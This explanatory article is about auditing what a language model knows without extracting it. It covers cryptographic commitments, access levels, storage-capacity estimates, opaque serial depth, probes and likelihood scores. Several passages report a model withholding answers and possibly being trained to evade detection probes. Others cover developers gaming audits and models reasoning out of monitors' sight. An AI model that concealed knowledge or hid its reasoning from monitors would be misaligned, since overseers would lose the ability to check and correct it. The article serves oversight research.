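# Auditing what an AI system knows without extracting it: what model inspection can and cannot establish

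## What does it mean to check a model's knowledge without extracting it?

In an audit of an AI model, an outside party (the auditor) checks a claim about what the model contains or can do. In the simplest kind, the auditor sends the model questions and grades the answers, but often this is not possible. The developer, who holds the model, may refuse to give anyone else a copy. The auditor's test may lose its value once the developer has seen it. And on some subjects, such as weapons or classified equipment, a correct answer itself leaks sensitive information. Researchers have proposed ways around these obstacles, including measurements inside the model, sealed hardware, cryptographic proofs and inspectors whom both sides trust, but these methods support quite different conclusions.

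In the example used from here on, a developer says that its 70-billion-parameter language model does not know the contents of a restricted 600,000-character technical manual. An auditor has the manual and has written 200 secret questions about it. The developer will not release the model, the auditor will not show the questions, and neither wants passages of the manual to appear in a chat log.

### The parts of a model

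Apertus is a real model of that size. Swiss public institutions publish it in full, including the training data, but the developer in the example publishes nothing of the kind.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its architecture is the design of the computation, including how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect. The 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025) has 80 layers, a vector of 8,192 numbers for each token, and 64 attention heads, which let the computation for one token draw on other tokens. The weights are the learned numbers used in this computation. At two bytes each, 70 billion of them take up about 140 gigabytes. The architecture can be described on a page and contains no facts about any manual, because everything the model has learned is in the weights.

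Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. In a model of this shape, each token leaves a vector of 8,192 numbers after each of 80 layers, or about 655,000 numbers in total, not counting the values inside the layers. These activations disappear after use unless someone records them. At the end, the model assigns a score, called a logit, to every text token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Apertus has 131,072 text tokens, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) kept that number when it added image and audio input to the family. A separate procedure then picks one token, so the answer a user reads shows only a small part of what the model computed.

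An auditor and a developer can each use a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file, to promise not to alter the file while keeping it secret. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define a commitment as the output of a function that takes a message (here, the file) and a fresh random number. They require that the commitment leak nothing about the message ("hiding") and that nobody can feasibly find a different message that fits the same commitment ("binding"). The random number matters when the message is short. Without it, a developer who guessed one of the auditor's questions could compute the fingerprint of the guess and check whether it matched the auditor's commitment.

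In the example, the developer commits to its weights, and the auditor commits to the 200 questions and the answer key. Recent designs include both kinds of commitment. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing commercial model services, the provider publishes a hash of its model at deployment but keeps the weights confidential. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes hardware that hashes the weights once at start-up, hashes every private input, and signs the results, so a regulator can later confirm which files went into a computation.

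The developer has to commit to a model before seeing the audit questions. Luck and colleagues show that a provider who sees the audit data first can train a model that passes on those data and fails on fresh samples of the same kind. If the developer in the example saw the 200 questions first, it could train its model to miss exactly those and still know the rest of the manual. The commitment would still be valid, since it proves only that the file stayed the same.

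### Three meanings of "know"

The claim "our model does not know the manual" can be about the facts the model stores, the tasks it can perform, or the text it was trained on. Evidence for the claim in one sense may give no support to it in another.

Take stored facts first. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact through ranking. For a given question, list the correct answers and the plausible wrong ones, form every pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and let a scoring method use the model to rate each answer. Then

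$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose one of the 200 questions asks for the operating pressure of a pump, and the auditor compares the model's score for the true value with its scores for four false ones. If the true value outscores three of the four, K is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and K = 1 counts as perfect knowledge. K depends on the scoring method, so a claim of ignorance is incomplete unless the auditor states the method. External scores use only the model's token probabilities. Internal scores may use its activations, which Gekhman and colleagues read with a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose.

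The comparison used about 1,700 questions about facts such as the author of a book or the record label of a musician. It tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters and drew 1,000 answers per question. Internal scores showed more knowledge than external ones in all three models, by 40% on average, with a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. These models are much smaller than the one in the example, and their results vary widely, so it is risky to assume the 40% average applies there. The 9% result is a bigger problem for an auditor, because it means a model can give a long run of wrong answers while storing the right one.

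*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) examines deliberate concealment, which none of those models was doing. A model that withholds an answer can give the same wrong output as one that never learned it. In Dingeto's experiments, an internal signal of recognition distinguished the two, but this method can fail if a model is trained to evade it.

Claims about which tasks a model can do need another kind of evidence. According to Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They use quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. A failed attempt is weak evidence against such a capability, because the prompt may have been poor or safety training may have produced a refusal. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*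 (2025) makes the same point by separating competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. An auditor who wants to show that a model cannot carry out a procedure from the manual therefore has to work on elicitation, which means trying to get the model to show the most it can do.

A model can also perform a task without having stored the relevant facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. The models lacked the stored knowledge but could still use the information when the prompt supplied it. At roughly four characters a token, the manual in the example comes to about 150,000 tokens, and Apertus 1.5 accepts 262,144 at once. Anyone with a copy could paste in the whole manual and ask for help with it, and the model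 might do well even if its weights stored none of the text. This is irrelevant if the worry is that strangers will learn the manual from the model. But if the worry is that the model will help a thief who already has the manual, a test of stored facts doesn't address it. Harding and Sharadin treat what a user can do with a model as a separate claim from what the model can do.

The third reading concerns training material, and a model's output is weak evidence of what that material contained. A common test is to give a model the start of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could complete from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new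 model still completed about 40% of them. Stricter filters, which also removed partial matches, cut this to about 1%. The passages that could still be completed had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, or followed a pattern simple enough to predict. Liu and colleagues also built training sets that taught a model to recite a chosen text, even though the sets shared no sequence with that text long enough for the filter to detect. A developer could therefore sell a model that recites the manual while saying, truthfully under its own definition, that the manual was never in the training data.

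A model can learn a fact without copying it from a text. In an experiment from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model then named the city as Paris. Filters can also miss material they were meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes early models that could produce basic French even though their training data seemed not to contain any, and notes that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents. A model may also fail to reproduce text it has read. Apertus 1.0 was trained with a method that suppresses word-for-word recall, so a failed completion test on such a model would be weak evidence about what it had read. Only the training records can settle the third claim, but they cannot show how much the model retained.

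### Three secrets

The developer's secrets are its weights, code and training details. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) give three reasons for protecting them in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*: training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, competitors could copy design improvements, and stolen weights could be misused.

The auditor has to keep the test secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train on them, by accident or on purpose. The scoring rule is also worth hiding. Bucknall and colleagues compare the situation to that of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from cues such as steering-wheel position and speed. An AI developer would hardly need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

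The hazardous or classified knowledge itself, which in the example is the manual, can also leak through either party. The auditor's questions reveal parts of it, and the model's correct answers would too, to staff who may not be cleared to read them.

Bucknall and colleagues put the conflict between the two parties into set notation. Write $I_D$ for the information that the developer holds and $I_A$ for what the auditor holds. Each has a private set, $P_D \subset I_D$ and $P_A \subset I_A$, which it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, which it may demand from the other for the evaluation to go ahead: $R_A \subset I_D$ for the auditor and $R_D \subset I_A$ for the developer. A privacy problem exists when one side requires something that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when this holds in both directions:

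$$P_D \cap R_A \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_A \cap R_D \neq \emptyset$$

In the example, the first overlap is that the auditor wants activations, or a version of the model without refusal training, and the developer guards both. The second is less direct. The developer doesn't need to read the 200 questions, but it does need to know that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits, and the obvious way to check is to watch every query, which would reveal the questions. Audits in 2025 mostly ran through an interface on the developer's own servers, where the developer could do this. Because of this risk, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private set.

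Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information, alongside facts, models and datasets, which suggests a way to shrink both overlaps. The developer could require only an assurance that the auditor ran a permitted test, and the auditor only an assurance that the answers came from the committed weights. Such assurances can come from an enclave, a sealed area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, or from a trusted inspector who sees both sides and reports the verdict.

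The notation fits the third secret less well. If the weights encode the manual, the developer already holds part of the auditor's private set, perhaps unknowingly. In that case, whether $P_A \cap I_D$ is empty is close to the question the audit is supposed to answer.

There are arguments against auditors keeping their tests secret. Publishing a test lets others judge its quality, and a developer who knows the method can help improve it. After the group now called METR audited one of its models, Anthropic said it thought it could have helped METR find more. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation scheme could certify auditors, and that developers could share more about the model instead of learning more about the test. The test questions for the manual can't be published, because they contain part of the information being protected. Without the developer's help, however, the auditor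 will probably elicit less.

### How much the auditor sees

Auditors commonly distinguish black-box access (inputs and outputs only), grey-box access (some internal signals as well) and white-box access (all internals, including weights). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This would suit the developer in the example, which objects more to losing the weights than to having someone measure them.

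An auditor needs more than access to the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combined model access with information about the model and time to work, and proposed three access levels, each of which includes what the previous level provides.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data | Time | Use in the example |
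|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, written reasoning, snapshots from training, versions without refusal training, safety filters on or off | Topics and sources left out, dual-use topics included | At least 20 business days | Ask the 200 questions without refusals in the way |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, choice of sampling method, further training on the auditor's data | As AL1 | At least 20 business days | Score every candidate answer and compute the external K |
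| AL3 | Activations, logits and gradients (how outputs respond to small changes in inputs or weights), further training towards a goal the auditor sets | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the developer selected them | More than 20 business days | Compute the internal K and check the training records |

Charnock and colleagues relate the levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. In some respects, practice fell short of even AL1. Outside evaluators, for example, had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the time of the proposal, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

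For the manual, the important difference is between AL2 and AL3. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model could give 1,000 wrong answers and still hold knowledge that showed up only in its activations, which AL2 does not include. But the levels rank only what the developer gives the auditor. An auditor with full AL3 access through the developer's own servers still has to enter the 200 secret questions on a machine that the developer can log.

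### Two questions for every audit

An auditor has to measure the right object. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, and treat prompts, filters and other attachments as background conditions. A commitment fixes a model in this sense but not a service, in which the same weights may run with a search tool that can find the manual online. The developer may also have reason to present one version for the audit and sell another, a risk that Bucknall and colleagues raise. The auditor therefore has to state whether the claim covers a file of weights, a product, or whatever the company is currently running.

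A measurement has what social scientists call construct validity if it supports the claim made from it. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with a man who says he can spot forged Ming vases. If an examiner tests him only on vases from the Yuan dynasty, his success proves little unless Yuan and Ming vases are much alike. The auditor in the example has one question for every 3,000 characters of the manual. Right answers would not show that the model knows the manual if a competent engineer could give them without having seen it, and obscure wording could lead a model that does know the manual to answer wrongly. Construct validity is independent of whether the model really gave the reported answers. A flawless cryptographic proof could establish that the committed weights gave 200 wrong answers, and the pump's operating pressure could still be in those weights.

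## What does a model's architecture reveal?

A developer that refuses to release its weights may still agree to show its design. In the example, the auditor would then receive a page or two of specifications and perhaps the code that runs the model, but none of the learned numbers. These features of the design matter most to an audit:

| Feature | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | Roughly how much the weights can store |
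| Layers and width | How many steps the model can compute between one written token and the next |
| Experts (alternative blocks, of which the model uses only a few for each token) | Whether the total size differs from the size in use |
| Context length | How much text a user can supply at once |
| Recurrent channels (repeated layers, or internal vectors fed back in place of words) | Whether the model can reason at length without writing anything down |
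| Retrieval, tools and stored memory | Which sources outside the weights can supply an answer |

The parameter count follows from the dimensions, so an auditor can check an advertised size with a calculator. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, give a formula for a design modelled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With $L$ layers of width $d$, the number of parameters outside the vocabulary table is

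$$P = L(12d^2 + 13d) + 2d$$

For 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this comes to 64.4 billion parameters. The vocabulary table, with one vector of 8,192 numbers for each of 131,072 tokens, adds 1.1 billion, and some models keep two such tables. The remaining few billion depend on details such as the width of the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately.

### How much the weights can hold

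Researchers convert a parameter count into an amount of knowledge by training models on data whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Picking one of 200 cities takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits, and picking one of 67,200 dates takes about 16 bits. The five attributes and a random pronoun total 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

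Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on these biographies. They calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored from how accurately it reproduced the attributes. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter across models of many sizes and shapes when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

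Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed meaning from the data altogether. They trained GPT-style models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, and drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no string helps to predict another. If a trained model gives the string $x$ a probability $p(x)$, a standard compression method can encode it in $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. The number of bits the model has memorised is the saving:

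$$m(x) = 704 + \log_2 p(x)$$

As the number of strings grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits in each parameter stored nothing.

Later measurements vary more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) used the same method on a model of 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.95 bits. *Linger and Lose* (2026) reports 3.0 to 3.3 bits for models of 10 and 25 million parameters, and 2.5 to 2.7 bits at 50 million. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorised random labels stored about 0.78 bits. Applying any of these figures to a model of 70 billion parameters means extrapolating to a model at least a thousand times larger than those measured.

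Basareh and colleagues question whether capacity grows in proportion to size. They argue that earlier experiments used too little training and tuning. They gave one-layer models up to 40,000 passes over random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest width that allowed perfect recall. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If that held for large models, they could store far more than earlier estimates. However, the vocabulary table also grew with the data, and Basareh and colleagues count it separately, so the result doesn't show that storage per parameter rises without limit.

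Morris and colleagues point out that measured capacities are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights. The only firm upper bound is the size of the file, because a parameter stored in 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits of information.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model in the example can hold about 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes, in a 140-gigabyte file. Suppose the developer trained it on 10 terabytes of text. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the corpus would still take up about 1.25 terabytes after ideal compression. That is about 40 times the estimated capacity and nine times the size of the whole file. Unless the corpus is extremely repetitive, the model cannot contain all of it word for word, whether the limit is the estimated capacity or the file size.

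The manual, by contrast, fits easily. Its 600,000 characters come to about 600,000 bits, or 75 kilobytes, which is 0.0002% of the estimated capacity. It would fit even under much less favourable assumptions. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored facts seen 100 times at a twentieth of the normal rate, or about 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, 70 billion parameters could still hold more than 5,000 such manuals, so no bound based on size can rule out that the model contains one.

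An adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to a finished model, could also hold the manual in a far smaller file. Tan and colleagues found that an adapter with 197,000 parameters stored between 620,000 and 653,000 random bits, slightly more than the manual contains. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up about 400 kilobytes. An auditor who has inspected the main design therefore still has to ask what else the developer loads with the model.

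To estimate a mixture-of-experts model's capacity, the auditor should use the total parameter count, even if the developer advertises only the parameters in use. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that two mixture-of-experts models kept their knowledge of rare words under heavy compression, which also suggests that capacity depends on the parameters stored.

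### One design, different knowledge

An architecture is a function $f(x, \theta)$ of an input $x$ and the weights $\theta$. An auditor who has only the architecture knows $f$ but not $\theta$. Morris and colleagues trained each of their architectures five times at each dataset size, using new random strings each time, so models with the same architecture memorised entirely different data.

Models with the same design and training data can still end up with different knowledge. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit numbers in some training records and trained the same adapter on them in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the correct answers, stored 92% of the secret bits. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret and so was not rewarded for doing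 so. A complete and truthful specification from the developer in the example would fit a model that had memorised the manual and one that had never seen it equally well.

The manual could also be outside the weights, on the web or in an index of documents that the product can search. Inspecting the design shows which outside sources the system can reach. An auditor can search stored memory if it consists of text, but not if it consists of activation vectors. If the system has no search, tools or memory, and its context window is too short for the manual, the manual's contents can come only from the weights or from excerpts in the prompt. This rules out some ways the developer's claim could be false, but only for the configuration the auditor inspected, since an operator can connect a search tool later.

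### How far a model can reason without writing

Architecture is better evidence about whether a model can reason at length without leaving a readable record. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that overseers can read these steps for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and warns that this opportunity may be fragile.

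In a transformer, the standard design, information passes up through the layers once for each token. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model outputs it as a token and then takes that token as input. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, the model can take between tokens. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) discusses the problem of deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem for networks of every size. A transformer that repeats its middle layers can solve it if the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

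Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this limit into a number. They break a model's computation into a circuit of elementary operations with at most two inputs each. Operations can run at the same time unless one needs the other's result, so adding up $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The depth of the computation is the longest chain of operations in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

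$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, and $P$ is a path through it. The size limit excludes a giant table of ready-made answers, which would be very shallow. Opaque serial depth applies the same measure to the stretches of computation between points a person can read, such as written tokens. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from circuits they can write down. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

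Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different elementary operations. Their approximation for a standard transformer that reads $S$ tokens is

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 ($2^{13}$) and a context of 262,144 tokens ($2^{18}$) has a depth of 80 × (52 + 18 + 17) = 6,960. The depth stays the same however many pages of reasoning the model writes, because the count restarts at every written token. Running all 80 layers four times per token would raise the depth to 27,840. Feeding the model's internal vectors back in place of words for 1,000 steps, as the COCONUT method does, would raise it to about 7 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in writing and has a depth above 17,000.

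These numbers don't show whether a model knows the manual. Even a shallow model could have memorized it, because recalling a pump's operating pressure does not take a long chain of reasoning. Experiments with looped models, which repeat some of their layers, separate memory from reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared a 24-layer model of a billion parameters with models that looped a smaller set of layers to the same total depth. The looped models did worse on questions that test memory but better on exercises that test only reasoning, despite having fewer parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the test with invented biographies and found that looping did not change how much a model could store, which stayed at about 2 bits per parameter.

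How much reasoning a model can hide depends largely on which parts of its computation count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes by refining a whole block of text over many steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the depth of its hidden computation at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people cannot read the states between steps, and at 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such cases by examining how the developer trained the model. They count a step as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, the developer has not since added other kinds of output, and no later change makes the tokens stand for a different type of data.

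This rule lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins. But it doesn't account for whether the text stays legible, so a model whose written reasoning becomes gibberish during training keeps its low score. The rule also depends on the training recipe, which an inspector can't determine from the design, so the developer would have to prove it separately.

The debate over OpenAI's Astra model shows that a claim about a model's current depth can leave its maximum depth unknown. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* in September that OpenAI had used looping in part of the model and that safety experts were alarmed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, guesses from this that Astra uses three or four loops. It also quotes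 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that the reply would be equally true if the number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had set it low for now. Huginn, an earlier looped model, was trained with up to 32 loops and could run with 64.

Sheffield and colleagues note that in some looped designs, different loops share stored intermediate results. Later loops on one token can then feed earlier loops on the next, so depth grows with the length of the text. An auditor would therefore want to know the depth over a whole answer as well as for a single token, along with the highest number of loops the model can usefully run.

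Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the same post, doubts that such limits are very useful. Specialists in circuit complexity told him that a bound on depth helps only if it is very low. If they are right, an auditor can infer little from a bound of 6,960 about what a model cannot do silently, but can still use it to compare designs.

### Checking a design that stays secret

Depth is easier to check in private than most properties of a model, because the calculation doesn't need the weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that computes an upper bound on depth from a model's code in a few seconds. For the Gemma 3 models, its bounds were about 28% higher than those they calculated by hand. The developer in the example could run such a program in an enclave and release only the result. The auditor would still need evidence that the program had analysed the same code that the developer's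 service runs, which a commitment alone does not provide.

Sheffield and colleagues advise developers with secret designs to report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counting both the same way. The ratio avoids much of the disagreement over how to count depth and reveals little about the design. Redwood Research, the safety research group where Sheffield and colleagues work, suggests in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) that outside evaluators could verify the figures without seeing the architecture. The evaluators would interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them. The proposal covers internal prototypes as well as released models. Interviews can reveal details that a single number omits, such as an adjustable loop count, but they only work if employees know the design and are willing to talk.

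An auditor can test a claim about a model's size without access to its weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a closed model's parameter count from the facts it knows, on the basis that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The method is probably more reliable for showing that a model is large than that it is small. A model that recalls a great many facts without a search tool can't be tiny, but a large model may recall few if its training data repeated them too rarely.

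Some proposed rules would depend on checks of this kind. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists rules that rival states might agree on and describes a verification system that would disclose only facts agreed in advance. One rule would stop the states from developing frontier models with "neuralese" architectures, which reason in internal states that people cannot read. Another would require developers to report both the model and the software around it, including search tools and memory.

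The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, makes the milder recommendation that developers should, other things being equal, prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until methods for reading internal states offer similar insight. A recommendation may not be enough, according to IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, because unreadable reasoning might deliver the same performance at lower cost, so a developer that avoids it could lose out to competitors. The paper's options range from voluntary agreements between companies to international agreements, and the choice depends on how much developers would have to give up.

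A ban on neuralese could forbid certain architectures, or it could require models to pass tests of whether monitors can follow their reasoning. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum debate, one participant argues that tests alone would make models look safer than they are, and suggests using both. One advantage of a rule on architecture is that a developer can apply it before paying for a training run. Limiting depth would make more sense than forbidding loops, however, because a 60-layer model that runs twice per token is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model.

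## What do a model's activations reveal?

Models with the same architecture can learn different things, so a specification can't confirm or refute the developer's claim about the manual. Activations depend on the weights as well as the input, and a model that has learned a text may process it differently from one that has not. An auditor with AL3 access, the highest of the three levels, can record activations and look for that difference.

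### From an activation to one number

The auditor starts by entering an input, such as a question about the pump's operating pressure followed by a candidate answer. Software on the developer's machine copies the activations at one point in the model, usually the vector for the last token after a chosen layer. In a model shaped like Apertus, this vector, $h$, has 8,192 entries. A probe has 8,192 weights of its own, $w$, and a constant, $b$. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

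$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A total of 1.2, for example, gives $p = 0.77$, the probe's estimate of the probability that the candidate is correct. The machine can repeat this for every question, combine the scores and release one number, so the activations never have to leave it.

The auditor must first find values for $w$ and $b$ using examples with known labels. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, describes a typical procedure. Researchers pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own mistakes where possible. They train a separate probe on each layer, keep the layer that does best on development questions, and report the average score that correct answers receive on a separate test set. That average alone doesn't show that the probe separates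 correct answers from incorrect ones, because a probe that gave every answer 0.9 would also average 0.9.

A more common measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure of knowledge introduced earlier, $K$, applies much the same idea to the candidate answers to a single question.

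### Likelihood as a test of familiarity

An auditor with only AL2 access can't use a probe but can see the model's token probabilities. The log-likelihood of an answer $a$ with $n$ tokens, given a question $q$, is

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, their product is 0.09 and the log-likelihood is −2.4. A score closer to zero means that the model gave the text a higher probability. The auditor can score a whole passage of the manual the same way and treat an unusually high score as a sign of familiarity.

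Text that is easy to predict also gets a high likelihood. A page of standard safety warnings would score well even in a model that had never seen the manual, while a fact the model learned in other words might score badly. Longer answers score lower because they contain more tokens, though auditors can partly correct for this by dividing by $n$. Membership inference, which uses such signals to test whether a text was in the training data, has further problems.

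Gekhman and colleagues compared likelihood with a probe on the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The most precise answer, "Volvo Buses", got almost zero, and the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and likelihood ranked only three of them correctly, so $K$ was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

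But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. An auditor who counted only scores above 0.5 as knowledge would have concluded that the model did not know the answer, even though $K$ was 1. The number an audit releases should therefore depend on how the candidates rank against each other.

An auditor can learn more from token probabilities by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability of the word "True". This measure, called P(True), raised $K$ to 0.625 in the bus example and beat the other output-based measures for every model and type of question that Gekhman and colleagues tested. It was also the main reason the gap between internal and external knowledge was as small as 14% for Llama. P(True) needs only AL2 access, so an auditor should try it before concluding that knowledge is visible only in the activations.

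### How much hidden knowledge is really hidden

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much apparently hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. They asked a model of 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from stated premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from its training data. Without a probe, the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" achieved an AUC of 0.887.

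This difference was larger for valid conclusions but always above zero, so the model always chose "yes". When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off, using a single number fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008. For this task, AL2 access would have given an auditor nearly all the information that the probe did.

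A misplaced cut-off can't explain the 40% average gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the candidates' ranking, and $K$ depends only on that ranking. The two experiments also tested different abilities, since Villuri and colleagues supplied the premises and Gekhman and colleagues asked for stored facts.

It is harder to dismiss their finding that, when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. In one comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Wrong answers were often fragments, which a reader could spot without looking at activations. A test on the manual should therefore use false pressures with the same units and number of digits as the true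 one.

The auditor should also let the model reason before answering. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) reports that leading models store nearly all the facts in its benchmark, and that many of their errors are failures of recall. Written reasoning recovered a substantial share of the facts that the models failed to recall without it. In *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026), reasoning on simple factual questions produced correct answers that the models otherwise almost never reached.

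Reasoning may help models less with rare facts. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each in Arabic and English. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, reasoning raised the share of known facts only from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. The contents of a restricted manual are probably more like these obscure facts than those in a general benchmark, unless the training data included many copies of the manual.

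### Estimating knowledge before the model answers

A probe can also estimate what a model knows about a subject from the subject's name alone. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave models the phrase "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. They took the activations at the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, then rescaled and averaged them. From this average, a probe predicted the share of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly.

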